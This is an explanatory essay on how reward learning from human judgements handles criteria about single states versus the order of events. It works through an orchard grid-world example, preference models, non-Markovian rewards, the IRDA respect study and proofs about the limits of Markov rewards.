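# Judging states and judging sequences: how the timing of human criteria affects reward learning

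## What is the difference between judging a state and judging a sequence?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave by trial and error. After each action in its environment, the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Somebody has to decide what earns a reward. This is easy in chess, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, but much harder for a goal like "behave decently towards the neighbours". One answer is reward learning, in which people watch the agent and judge it, and a second program estimates from their judgements how much reward each step deserves.

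People sometimes judge an agent by the state at one moment (whether it is in its own orchard) and sometimes by the order of its steps (whether it cleared the garbage before taking an apple). Most reward learning treats a judgement as a sum of scores for single steps. Such a sum suits the first kind of judgement far better than the second, and it cannot express some rules about order, whatever the scores.

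### An agent in an orchard

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a small grid world in which both kinds of judgement come up. The six-by-six grid contains apples and garbage and is divided into four three-by-three orchards, each owned by a different agent. People judged whether the blue agent behaved respectfully. The other three agents are grey background agents, two of which stay still while the third moves around. The blue agent earns reward for picking apples but none for collecting garbage. Below, g stands for picking up a piece of garbage and a for picking an apple.

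*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, sets out the field's standard vocabulary, which fits this world easily. A *state* is the description of the world at one moment that the agent or the reward function receives. In the orchard it could be a map of where the four agents stand and where the remaining apples and garbage lie. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as moving one cell or picking something up. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and the part of it up to a given step is the *history* at that step. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, possibly with some randomness, and training means changing the policy.

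The *reward function* gives a number to each step, and the *return* is what these numbers come to over the whole trajectory:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,u_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory of $T$ steps, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ is the action at that step (the letter a already stands for apples), and $r$ is the reward function. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an apple is worth 1 and garbage 0. With $\gamma=1$, the sequences g, a, a and a, a, g both have a return of 2. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first comes to 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 and the second to 1 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.90. Discounting therefore makes timing matter, but here it favours the agent that leaves the garbage for last.

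Sutton and Barto's chapter also advises that the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program should earn reward only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them and lose the game. This advice is sound when the steps are only a means to an end. But someone who minds that the agent took apples before clearing any garbage may care about the order itself. If so, the order is part of what the agent should achieve, and the reward has to account for it somehow.

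### How judgements become rewards

Asking people for a score at every step works badly. They find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. One reason, according to *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), is that a person giving absolute scores has to remember a scale, and the scale drifts. The usual method is therefore the *preference comparison*, in which a person sees two trajectories, or pieces of them, and picks the better one. In the experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the pieces were video clips one to two seconds long. An average comparison took three to five seconds, and half an hour to five hours of comparisons was enough for a whole experiment.

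To get from choices to numbers, researchers assume a formula for how people choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give in this form:

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(\tau_2)-R(\tau_1)\big)}$$

The left side is the probability that the person prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to trajectory $\tau_2$. The right side applies the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, to the difference in returns. Equal returns give a probability of one half. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict how often the stronger player wins from the gap between two players' ratings.

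If an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for each step outside its own orchard, with no discounting, a trajectory with three apples and no trespass has a return of 3, and one with four apples and three steps of trespass has a return of 1. The difference is 2, and the formula predicts that a person will choose the first trajectory 88 percent of the time. Bewley and colleagues divide the difference by a "temperature", which sets how consistent people are. The same difference gives 98 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and 73 percent at a temperature of 2. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. That would lower the 88 percent to 84.

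In practice, the choices are known and the rewards are not, so a program looks for the reward function that makes people's choices most probable. If the judges keep choosing the trajectory with the fourth apple and the trespass, the estimated penalty for trespass shrinks. A reward function learned from human judgements in this way is called a *reward model*. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the agent to collect as much of that reward as it can. Usually the two processes alternate, with people comparing examples of the agent's new behaviour and the program using those comparisons to improve the reward model.

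The Bradley-Terry formula needs only one number for each trajectory, and that number doesn't have to be a sum over steps. Treating it as a sum is a further assumption, which the method of Bewley and colleagues keeps separate. The method first estimates a value for each whole trajectory from the comparisons alone. It then splits these values into rewards for single transitions (a transition is a state, an action and the next state). If a judge cares about the order of events, the first stage can preserve that preference by giving a higher value to a trajectory with the right order, so the preference can only be lost in the second stage.

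Christiano and colleagues' formula has no discounting, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this amounts to treating the judge as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. In another footnote, they note that the reward could instead depend on the whole sequence of observations and be computed by a recurrent neural network (a network that carries information forward from step to step). In their experiments, the reward depended on the current observation and action or, for the Atari video games, on the last four observations.

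### What people can hold against an agent

Criteria for an agent's behaviour differ in how much of the trajectory a judge needs to see to check them. A judge can check a *present-state criterion* from a single state, or from a state and the action taken there. Checking a *sequence criterion* takes several steps of the trajectory. There are several kinds of sequence criteria, and all of them can occur in the orchard example.

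| Criterion | Example in the orchard | What one needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | The agent is in its own orchard | One state |
| Single event | The agent picks an apple that belongs to a neighbour | One state and the action |
| End state | No garbage is left when the run ends | The last state |
| Duration or count | The agent spends at most three steps in a neighbour's orchard | All the steps, in any order |
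| Order | The agent picks up some garbage before its first apple | The steps in their order |
| Response | After a neighbour has cleared garbage for the agent, the agent clears some for the neighbour | What the neighbour did, and what the agent did afterwards |

The fourth row gives a sequence criterion that doesn't depend on order. Shuffling the steps of the run would leave the count the same, but under the criteria in the last two rows it can turn a pass into a fail.

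Demands like these appear in published requirements for robots. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) collected 245 requirements for mobile robots from the robotics literature and sorted them into 22 recurring patterns. These include avoiding a place throughout, entering it at most a given number of times, visiting places in a fixed order, and reacting to an event. They then checked the patterns against 1,251 formal specifications, most of them from tools that practitioners use, and found that the patterns could produce 1,154 (92 percent). *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) takes its templates from this catalogue, including one for "avoid this until that has happened". This evidence covers the requirements engineers write down for mobile robots, and doesn't show how often an ordinary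 observer applies such criteria.

Menghi and colleagues also found that ordinary language is vague about order. "The robot shall visit the kitchen and the office" may or may not mean the kitchen first. Even "in order" has several readings. Suppose the instruction in the orchard is "garbage, then apples". The loosest reading requires only that some apple follow some garbage, so the sequence a, g, a passes. A stricter reading forbids any apple before the first piece of garbage, so a, g, a fails but g, g, a passes. The strictest reading in the catalogue also forbids a second piece of garbage before the first apple, so g, g, a fails too. Two judges who both say they want the garbage first could therefore disagree about many trajectories.

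### From moments to a whole run

A criterion about the present state does not by itself determine how good a trajectory was. "The agent is in its own orchard" can be true at some steps and false at others. To judge the whole trajectory, the judge needs a rule for combining those steps, such as requiring the criterion to hold always, at the end, most of the time, or at least once.

In two runs of twenty steps, one agent leaves its orchard for one step and another leaves for ten. Both are back by the last step. If the rule is "at the end", both pass. If it is "more than half of the time", the first passes with nineteen steps out of twenty and the second just fails with ten. If it is "always", both fail equally because "always" has no degrees. A penalty of 1 for each step outside instead gives the first agent −1 and the second −10.

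Research on safe reinforcement learning has had to address this gap, because "never hit a pedestrian" is an "always" rule. The older approach limits the total cost that a policy accumulates on average. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, explains that a requirement that must hold at every step is a special and harder case. A limit on the average is too lenient for such a requirement. In the orchard example, suppose the limit is an average of one step outside per run. A policy that stays inside in nine runs out of ten and spends ten steps outside in the tenth averages exactly one, so it meets the limit. More recent work such as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the familiar sum of rewards for performance and adds the safety condition as a separate constraint on every time step.

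A sum can express "always" if we add a threshold. *FISAR* (2020), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, counts 1 for every violation, uses no discounting, keeps the run finite, and requires the total to be no more than zero. The two agents above have totals of 1 and 10, so both fail, as they should. But an agent that simply maximises its return has no threshold, so it can offset violations with other rewards. If an apple earns 2 points and each step outside loses 1, an agent that takes three steps outside and collects two apples gains one point overall.

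The sum may still be the right model. Many people would think ten steps of trespass are worse than one, and scores of −1 and −10 represent their view better than two identical fails. Others would say that the agent either respected the boundary or did not. The phrase "in its own orchard" doesn't settle which view the judge meant, but a learning method that adds up scores assumes the first view before it is given any comparisons.

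### The same rule, with and without a map

A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action (some papers add the next state). A *non-Markovian reward* also depends on earlier steps. If $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions, a Markov reward is a function on $S\times A$, and a non-Markovian reward is a function on $(S\times A)^*$, the set of finite sequences of state-action pairs. The name comes from the Markov property, which means that once the present state is known, knowing the past doesn't improve predictions.

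Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagine a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for one earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the same action in the same state sometimes deserves a reward and sometimes does not. A robot that learns from such states may learn never to make coffee, or to make it all the time regardless of requests, depending on how often people ask and how much coffee costs to make.

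The rule "coffee only on request" is non-Markovian only under this description of the world. If the robot also has a variable that records whether an order is open, the reward becomes Markov, though the rule is unchanged. More generally, Sutton and Barto call the Markov property a restriction on the state, which must include whatever in the past makes a difference to the future.

Two similar-sounding rules from the orchard show that what the state contains affects whether a rule can be judged from a single state. The first is "no apple while garbage remains". If the state is a map of the remaining garbage, the map and the action are enough to detect a violation. No history is needed, even though the rule seems to be about doing one thing before another. If the state is only the contents of the agent's cell, it doesn't show whether garbage remains elsewhere. Even the full history may not show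 this, since the agent may never have visited some parts of the orchard.

The second rule, "some garbage was picked before the first apple", can't be judged from the current map alone. Suppose one run starts with three pieces of garbage, and the agent picks up one of them before its first apple. Another run starts with two pieces, and the agent goes straight for the apple. When each agent picks its apple, the maps can be identical, with two pieces of garbage left and every agent in the same position. The first agent has kept the rule and the second has broken it, but a reward function that receives only the map and the action must give both the same number. The map would be enough if every run began with the same known layout of three pieces and any missing piece must have been picked up by the agent. In the orchard, that second condition is uncertain because one of the neighbours also moves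 about.

The same thing happens when the state is an image. In a task in *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), the agent receives an image of its surroundings and has to visit certain items. The image shows whether the agent is standing on an item now but not which items it visited before, so a reward for visiting them in the right order is non-Markovian with respect to the image.

*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) suggests that non-Markovian tasks are arguably more the norm than Markovian ones. A rich enough state would make nearly all tasks Markovian, so this claim can hardly be right or wrong about tasks in themselves, but it is plausible about the states that engineers actually write down. Those states mostly record where things are, while much of what people care about is how they got there. A person who watches the orchard from the start easily remembers the first piece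 of garbage, but the reward function can use only what its designer put into the state, often before anybody knew what the judges would care about.

Gaon and Brafman note that, pathological cases aside, it is always possible to make the reward Markov by adding enough information to the state. The crude way is to store the entire history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. Even if the state recorded only whether each step was g, a or neither, a run of twenty steps would have about 3.5 billion possible histories, and the agent would meet almost none of them twice. The rule about the first apple needs only one yes-or-no entry beside the map, recording whether the agent has picked up any garbage so far. That is enough to catch every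 violation when it happens.

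## What criteria do people use when they judge an agent?

The orchard comes from a study in which people explained in their own words why an agent had behaved well or badly. Blair, Larson and Law first described the study in a 2024 preprint, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*. Blair and colleagues published a shorter, peer-reviewed version in 2025, which differs in a few details.

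The research mainly aimed to capture each person's own idea of a value instead of averaging over a crowd. Participants also gave reasons for their verdicts, which provide some evidence of how often people care about the order of events. In Study 1, 21 people judged whether the blue agent in the orchard behaved respectfully. In Study 2, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in an emergency.

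### From explanations to a reward model

The participants in Study 1 came from the University of Waterloo in Canada and were 18 to 39 years old, and more than half of them knew little about reinforcement learning. The researchers explained the rules of the grid world thoroughly, so that any disagreement would come from opinions, not misunderstandings. Each participant then had a written dialogue with the Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA) system, labelled 50 trajectories as respectful or not, and gave a short interview. On average, the dialogue took 16 minutes and the labelling took 14.

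IRDA selects a few trajectories from a pool of more than 1,000, aiming for varied behaviour. It represents each trajectory as numbers that record where the agents, apples and garbage are at every step. It then uses k-means clustering to group similar trajectories and picks the one closest to the average of each group. The participant watches a video of each selected trajectory and explains in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful.

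A large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text) is given these explanations and predicts which features of the behaviour matter to the participant. It also suggests others. If someone objects to the agent leaving its orchard, for example, the model might suggest considering whether the agent helps with the garbage or steals apples. Participants reply and can explain the same trajectories again if they change their minds, as seven of the 21 did.

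Next, the language model tries to label new trajectories itself. Its output includes a probability $p_1$ for the label "respectful" and a probability $p_0$ for "disrespectful", from which Blair and colleagues calculate its uncertainty about a trajectory $\tau$:

$$U(\tau)=1-|p_1(\tau)-p_0(\tau)|$$

Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an uncertainty of 0.02, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.90. IRDA shows the participant the trajectory with the highest uncertainty and asks for another explanation. The full method repeats this until the uncertainty falls below a threshold, but the researchers allowed only one round to save time.

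The finished reward model is the language model with the whole conversation added to its input. It takes a new trajectory as text, with a map of the grid for each step and notes on important events. It then returns a single output for the whole trajectory, which is 1 if $p_1$ is larger than $p_0$ and 0 otherwise. This output doesn't have to be a sum over steps, so the model could, in principle, respond to the order of events.

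### Twelve features of respectful behaviour

To find out what participants meant by respect, Blair and colleagues read the conversations several times and compiled a list of twelve features that people mentioned. They assign only a few examples to a temporal type, such as staying in one's own orchard (a single moment) and picking up garbage before an apple (several steps). The right-hand column below extends this distinction to the whole list. It is an interpretation of their short definitions, and some entries are open to dispute.

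| Feature | What the participant looks for | Temporal type |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in own quadrant | The agent stays in the orchard it owns | Present state |
| In quadrant while owner was gone | The agent enters a neighbour's orchard in the neighbour's absence | Single event |
| Taking others' apples | The agent picks apples in orchards it does not own | Single event |
| Eats own apples | The agent eats apples in its own orchard | Single event |
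| Picks up own garbage | The agent picks up garbage in its own orchard | Single event |
| Picks up others' garbage | The agent picks up garbage in other orchards | Single event |
| Task completion | The agent finishes, or works towards, what the participant thinks its task is | End state, or progress over several steps |
| Interferes with others | The agent blocks, follows or crowds another agent | One state for crowding, several steps for following |
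| Time in others' quadrants | How long the agent spends in other orchards | Duration |
| Efficiency | The agent wanders without collecting anything or repeats futile movements | Several steps |
| Picks up garbage before apple | The agent picks up garbage before it eats apples | Order |
| Tit for tat | The agent does something that another agent did to it first | Response |

On this reading, a judge can check six of the twelve features from one state, with or without an action. For four others the judge needs to see several steps, and the remaining two could belong to either group. Only the last two rows clearly depend on the order of events.

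The best-known example of a criterion about order, "picks up garbage before apple", is ambiguous. It could mean that the agent picks up some garbage before its first apple, which requires memory to judge, or that it never picks up an apple while any garbage remains, which requires only the current map. The definition fits both readings, and the participants may not all have meant the same one.

Tit for tat is different because it can excuse behaviour that would otherwise count against the agent. Some participants thought that entering a neighbour's orchard was respectful if the neighbour had entered the agent's orchard first. This rule came up even though there were few chances to apply it, since the two stationary neighbours could not visit anybody.

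Most participants ranked features by importance or made one depend on another, rather than just counting good and bad ones. Participant P1 cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while P5, P7 and P10 each used seven features. Only one pair of participants used exactly the same set.

### How much the judges disagreed

All 21 participants labelled the same 50 trajectories, so the researchers could measure how far they agreed. They used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement between pairs of judges with the agreement that chance would produce:

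$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the share of pairs that agree, averaged over the trajectories, and $P_e$ is the share that would agree if everyone assigned labels at random with the same overall frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Blair and colleagues found a kappa of 0.336 for agreement between participants, which counts as "fair" on a common scale. If half of all labels were "respectful", chance agreement would be 50 percent, and this kappa would mean that two participants agreed on 67 percent of the trajectories. If one label made up 80 percent of the total, chance agreement would be 68 percent, and they would agree on 79 percent. One passage of the preprint gives a kappa of 0.23, which would also count as "fair", but two other passages and the published version give 0.336, so 0.23 is probably left over from an earlier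 draft or a mistake.

The researchers also compared the features that different participants used. For each pair of participants, they calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features both people used divided by the number that at least one of them used. The average over all pairs was 0.357. For comparison, two people who use four features each and have two in common have a similarity of 2/6, or 0.33.

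People who agree that an agent should be respectful can therefore mean different things by it. Some of this disagreement could come from timing, for example if one judge forgives a late clean-up that another holds against the agent. But kappa and Jaccard similarity don't distinguish timing from other sources of disagreement. Judges who use only present-state criteria can also disagree, for instance if one minds trespass and the other minds theft.

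### How well the models predicted the labels

The researchers tested each reward model on 20 of the trajectories its participant had labelled. Because one label was much more common than the other in Study 1, they used balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on respectful trajectories and accuracy on disrespectful ones. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent on this measure, regardless of how common each label is.

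They compared IRDA with a version that left out the reflective dialogue, adapted from the method in *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon et al., 2023). They also trained small neural networks, some on one participant's labels and some on all participants' labels pooled. In Study 2 they measured ordinary accuracy.

| Model | Examples used | Study 1, balanced accuracy | Study 2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
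| IRDA | 4 explained trajectories (6 scenarios in Study 2) | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 4 (6 in Study 2) | 59% | 53% |
| Individual network | 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Pooled network | 630 labels (270 in Study 2) | 48% | 77% |

In Study 1, the reflective dialogue was associated with a gain of 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 13), but reflection may not account for all of it. According to the preprint, the simpler system received only the explanations from before the dialogue, so it would also have lacked the participant's answer about the most uncertain trajectory. In the published version, however, the simpler system includes trajectories chosen for uncertainty. Participants also labelled their 50 trajectories after the dialogue, so if they changed their minds during it, the simpler system had to predict their new judgements from their old explanations.

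Blair and colleagues take the pooled network's failure as evidence that people define respect differently. The individual networks beat chance with 30 labels each, but the pooled network did not, even with 21 times as many. If disagreement were only random noise, pooling should have helped.

However, the pooled network had many more labels than trajectories to learn from. Everybody labelled the same 50 runs, so the 630 labels cover at most 50 different ones, and probably only 30, since the researchers set 20 aside for testing. The kappa also implies that pooling should have helped somewhat. Let $p$ be the share of "respectful" labels, and $d$ the probability that, of two randomly chosen judges, the first says "respectful" and the second does not. If one participant's labels serve as predictions of another's, the balanced accuracy over all pairs is

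$$1-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d}{p}+\frac{d}{1-p}\right)=1-\frac{d}{2p(1-p)}=\frac{1+\kappa}{2}$$

because, with two labels, $\kappa$ equals $1-d/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. With $\kappa=0.336$ this comes to 67 percent. Asking one other participant would thus have predicted a person's labels far better than the pooled network did, so disagreement can't be the whole reason for its 48 percent. The network also had trouble carrying over what it had learned to new trajectories. This is unsurprising, since a run of 30 steps, encoded as three six-by-six arrays per step, consists of 3,240 numbers.

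By the same calculation, IRDA's 68 percent means that after 15 minutes of conversation, the model predicted a participant's labels about as well as another participant's labels would have. The comparison is rough because the 68 percent is an average over individual participants on 20 trajectories, while the kappa was calculated on all 50.

It is also unclear which language model achieved this. The preprint says GPT-4 Turbo guessed at participants' features, while the published version says the whole system ran on GPT-3.5 and reports the same results. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of what newer models could do.

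### Were sequence criteria really common?

In the preprint, Blair and colleagues call the "prevalence" of non-Markovian features an important finding. They write that participants often judged sequences of actions, such as picking up garbage before an apple or entering an orchard that another agent had visited earlier. In the published version, they make no claim about prevalence and say only, more carefully, that the features ranged from static properties to sequences of several steps.

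The study's evidence supports the careful statement much better. The preprint charts which participants used which features, but its text gives no count for any of the sequence features. Its definition of tit for tat mentions "some participants", so presumably more than one person used it. The most common feature was staying in one's own orchard, which is a present-state criterion, although participants often found other features more important.

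The number of features on the list can't replace the missing counts. Four of the twelve features might be the main concern of most participants, or each might come from one or two people. The three participants with seven features must each have used at least one that wasn't among the six single-step features, but it could have been task completion, which a judge may be able to check at the end. P1 used no sequence criterion.

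Counting the people who mention order would not show how often it decided a verdict. Suppose a participant says that garbage should come before apples but finds any trespass disrespectful, whatever the order. If the agent trespasses in most of the 50 trajectories, order will rarely affect that participant's labels. To measure its effect, researchers could show pairs of runs with the same events in a different order, such as g, a, a and a, a, g, keeping the agent's position and everything else as similar as possible. They could then check whether people who mention order label the two runs differently, and whether people who never mention it also do.

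The origin of the sequence criteria is also uncertain, because the researchers drew up their list from the complete conversations, in which the language model had suggested features of its own. In the interviews, several participants said that these suggestions had changed their definition of respect, and two (P3 and P20) said they had thought about respect in new ways. Definitions often started out simple, with a boundary or a task such as collecting one's own apples. Two of the three people who used seven features, P7 and P10, began this way.

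A short questionnaire might therefore miss criteria that people reach only after seeing many examples, while a dialogue might lead them to adopt criteria it suggests. Neither version reports which features participants raised by themselves. A view adopted after a suggestion is no less sincere, since people often work out what they think about an unfamiliar case only when they have to discuss it. But the study shows what people will endorse in conversation, which may be more than they would notice while watching.

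Finally, the setting limited what participants could care about. Blair and colleagues chose a single value, respect among neighbours, to keep the variation manageable, and this value seems to make people think about turn-taking and returning favours. They acknowledge that their participants were fairly similar, so the results may not apply to other people or values.

### Did reading the whole trajectory help?

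Blair and colleagues also argue in the preprint that the reward model naturally accommodates features that span several steps, because it reads entire trajectories. The model does receive the information it needs, but the accuracy figures aren't enough to determine whether it used that information correctly.

A model could reach 68 percent by using only trespass and theft. The researchers report one average for all 21 participants, which doesn't show that the model learned rules about order. Showing that would require separate results for participants who used such rules, or for trajectories where order affected the judgment.

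The models compared with IRDA all had access to the same history. The version without reflection read whole trajectories as text, and the neural networks received a numerical encoding of the whole trajectory. The gap between 68 and 59 percent therefore can't come from IRDA's access to earlier steps. It would be useful to compare IRDA with a model trained on the same explanations that scores each step separately and adds up the scores. If that model did as well as IRDA, single-step rewards would be good enough for these judges in this world, whatever they said about order.

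The researchers did not train an agent on any of the reward models either. They point out that Kwon and colleagues found that agents trained on more accurate reward models were more accurate themselves. But training can lead an agent to any behaviour that earns a reward, including behaviour unlike anything in the 50 labelled trajectories. A reward model that mostly ignores order could do well on those 50 and still reward an agent for taking the apples first.

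### Driving dilemmas without a history

Study 2 used scenarios from the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about self-driving cars. In each scenario, a car's brakes have failed and it can continue straight or swerve, with different people or animals dying in each case. The nine participants chose an outcome in 50 scenarios and explained some of their choices to IRDA.

Blair and colleagues found nine features in these explanations. Participants considered the number of deaths, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were human, and the victims' age, gender, chances of survival and value to society. They also considered whether the car protected its passengers and whether it kept to its original path. The scenario description and the choice made are enough to check all nine features. Eight of the nine participants wanted to minimise deaths, and eight considered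 the traffic rules.

Agreement was higher than in the orchard, with a kappa of 0.460 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.464. Pooling also worked much better, and both kinds of network beat IRDA. When the networks were given images instead of a list of 26 numbers, the pooled network stayed at 77 percent, while the individual networks dropped to 67 percent. A kappa of 0.460 means that pairs of participants agreed on at least 73 percent of the scenarios on average, so copying another participant's judgments would have beaten IRDA's 65 percent in this study.

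The two studies don't establish that people agree more when time plays no part, because the studies also differ in the question, the number of participants and the way the networks received the scenarios. Sequence criteria were also unlikely to appear in Study 2, because each scenario was a single decision with no history. People who judge a driver in real life may care whether he had been speeding for the last ten minutes, but participants in the Moral Machine had no way to express this.

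### What other studies asked people

Research on robot motion examines timing directly. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018) studied how a robot could use movement to show what it was trying to do and why it could not do it. The researchers divided the movement into an attempt and a return to the starting position, and varied the speed of each. Sixty people watched videos of three combinations and, overall, preferred a fast attempt followed by a return at moderate speed. A single frame doesn't show how fast a robot is moving, so this preference concerns several moments together. But the experimenters chose to vary timing, and participants compared how well the movement communicated, which is different from judging whether a robot behaved well.

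In one experiment in *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), ten people watched a robot arm and compared a baseline movement with versions in which the timing of one phase had changed. They rated each movement for confidence, hesitation and rushedness, among other things. Words like "hesitation" show that everyday language has names for patterns in time. But the questionnaire supplied these words, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the viewers would have thought of hesitation by themselves.

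Open questions come closer to that. *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018) used 20 versions of a robot's movement, fast or slow, with or without a pause, and with different changes of speed. It asked people open-ended questions about what they inferred about the robot, to avoid pushing them towards one interpretation. Like the orchard study, this lets people use their own terms. But the study asked what the robot seemed to be like, and an observer can find a robot hesitant without thinking less of it.

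Other studies ask people for moral or social judgements but give them little chance to judge timing. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) reuses experiments by de Graaf and Malle, in which people rated how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviours were. One item describes a robot nurse taking care of an ill boy in a hospital, and people rate how desirable this is from −5 to 5. Someone who thinks the nurse should ask the boy before touching him can't say so, because the item describes one activity without its steps. Ratings of this kind can show which behaviours people like, but not whether they care about the order of the steps.

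Methods for designing rewards can exclude sequence criteria in a similar way. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), one language model simulates a person with a stake in the task, and another leads a conversation about what that person wants. The models identify which objectives can be measured from the agent's observations and turn these into small programs. Each program receives one state, the action taken there and the next state, and the reward is a weighted sum of the programs' outputs. If the simulated person wants garbage collected before apples, and the observations don't record the garbage already collected, no program of this form can check the rule.

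## Can a reward for single steps express a rule about order?

Suppose a judge in the orchard wants the agent to pick up a piece of garbage and then an apple. The agent picks up one thing at each step of a two-step run, and the state doesn't record what it has already picked up. A reward for single steps then consists of two numbers, $r(g)$ for garbage and $r(a)$ for an apple. The judge prefers ga (garbage, then apple) to both ag, which has the wrong order, and gg, which has no apple, but no choice of $r(g)$ and $r(a)$ produces this ranking.

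### Two steps in the orchard

With a discount factor $\gamma$, the returns are

$$R(ga)=r(g)+\gamma r(a),\qquad R(ag)=r(a)+\gamma r(g),\qquad R(gg)=r(g)+\gamma r(g)$$

Subtracting the other two from the first gives

$$R(ga)-R(ag)=(1-\gamma)\big(r(g)-r(a)\big),\qquad R(ga)-R(gg)=\gamma\big(r(a)-r(g)\big)$$

Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the first difference is zero, so ga and ag tie. If $\gamma$ is strictly between 0 and 1, ga beats ag only if garbage has a higher reward than an apple, and it beats gg only if an apple has a higher reward than garbage, so ga can't beat both. If $\gamma$ is 0, the second step adds nothing to the total, so ga and gg tie.

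The returns for $\gamma=0.9$ show what happens instead:

| Run | $r(g)=2$, $r(a)=1$ | $r(g)=1$, $r(a)=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ga | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| ag | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| gg | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| aa | 1.9 | 3.8 |

If garbage earns more, the agent does best to collect only garbage, and if apples earn more, only apples. This is also true of longer runs, because the return of a mixed run, with or without discounting, is a weighted average of the returns of the all-garbage and all-apple runs of the same length, so it can't be higher than both.

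An agent that decides from the same state can't follow the rule reliably either. If it picks up garbage with probability $p$ at each step, it produces ga with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. A better reward would hardly help this agent unless it could also tell what it had already done.

The proof depends on the state having no clock. With a clock, the designer could give one point for garbage at the first step and one for an apple at the second, and ga would score highest. But a clock is no longer enough once runs have three steps and the agent can also do nothing (n). The runs gan and nga both satisfy the judge, while ggn fails because it has no apple and naa fails because it has no garbage. At each step, the two good runs together contain the same events as the two bad runs. Whatever each event earns at each step, the two pairs have the same total, so the good runs can't both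 score higher than the bad ones.

### Three ways to define a task

The judge's ranking of runs is one way to say what the agent should do. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered this and two others in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They wanted to test the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that anything we mean by a goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In their thought experiment, Alice knows what she wants and has to express it as a Markov reward for Bob, a reward-maximising agent.

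Alice can express her wish as a *set of acceptable policies*. A reward captures it if all the acceptable policies have the same value (expected return) from the start state and every other policy has a lower value. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as the worst of them beats the best unacceptable one. Alice can also give a *policy ordering*, which ranks some policies above others and may leave some pairs unranked. Or she can give a *trajectory ordering*, which does the same for trajectories of a fixed length, and the reward must then give those trajectories returns that match her ranking. The judge who wants garbage and then an apple has a trajectory ordering in mind.

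Abel and colleagues proved that for each of these three kinds of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward can express. One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions. Suppose the agent goes back and forth between two trees in the orchard, and at each tree it can either clear garbage or pick an apple. Alice wants it to clear at one tree and pick at the other, but she doesn't mind which. She therefore accepts the policies ga (clear at the left tree, pick at the right) and ag (the reverse), and she rejects gg and aa.

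Whatever the agent does, it moves on to the other tree. The value of a policy is therefore one amount for its choice at the left tree plus another for its choice at the right tree, which means that

$$V_{ga}+V_{ag}=V_{gg}+V_{aa}$$

The values of gg and aa have the same sum as those of ga and ag. If ga and ag share the highest value, gg and aa must equal it too, since neither can exceed it. Any reward that makes Alice's two policies optimal therefore also makes the two she rejects optimal. The looser version fails too, because two good policies can't both have higher values than two bad ones when the pairs have equal sums. A reward could express Alice's rule if she rejected only aa. Clearing could then earn more than picking at each tree, which would rank gg first, aa last and the other two policies in between.

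The right choice at one tree here depends on the choice at the other, but a single-step reward scores each choice separately. This is a problem even though the order of events doesn't matter to Alice. A rule about order creates the same problem across time, because the right choice at one step depends on an earlier choice.

In another of their counterexamples, which is less interesting, Alice accepts only a policy that would act correctly in a state the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce the same behaviour, so no reward can separate them.

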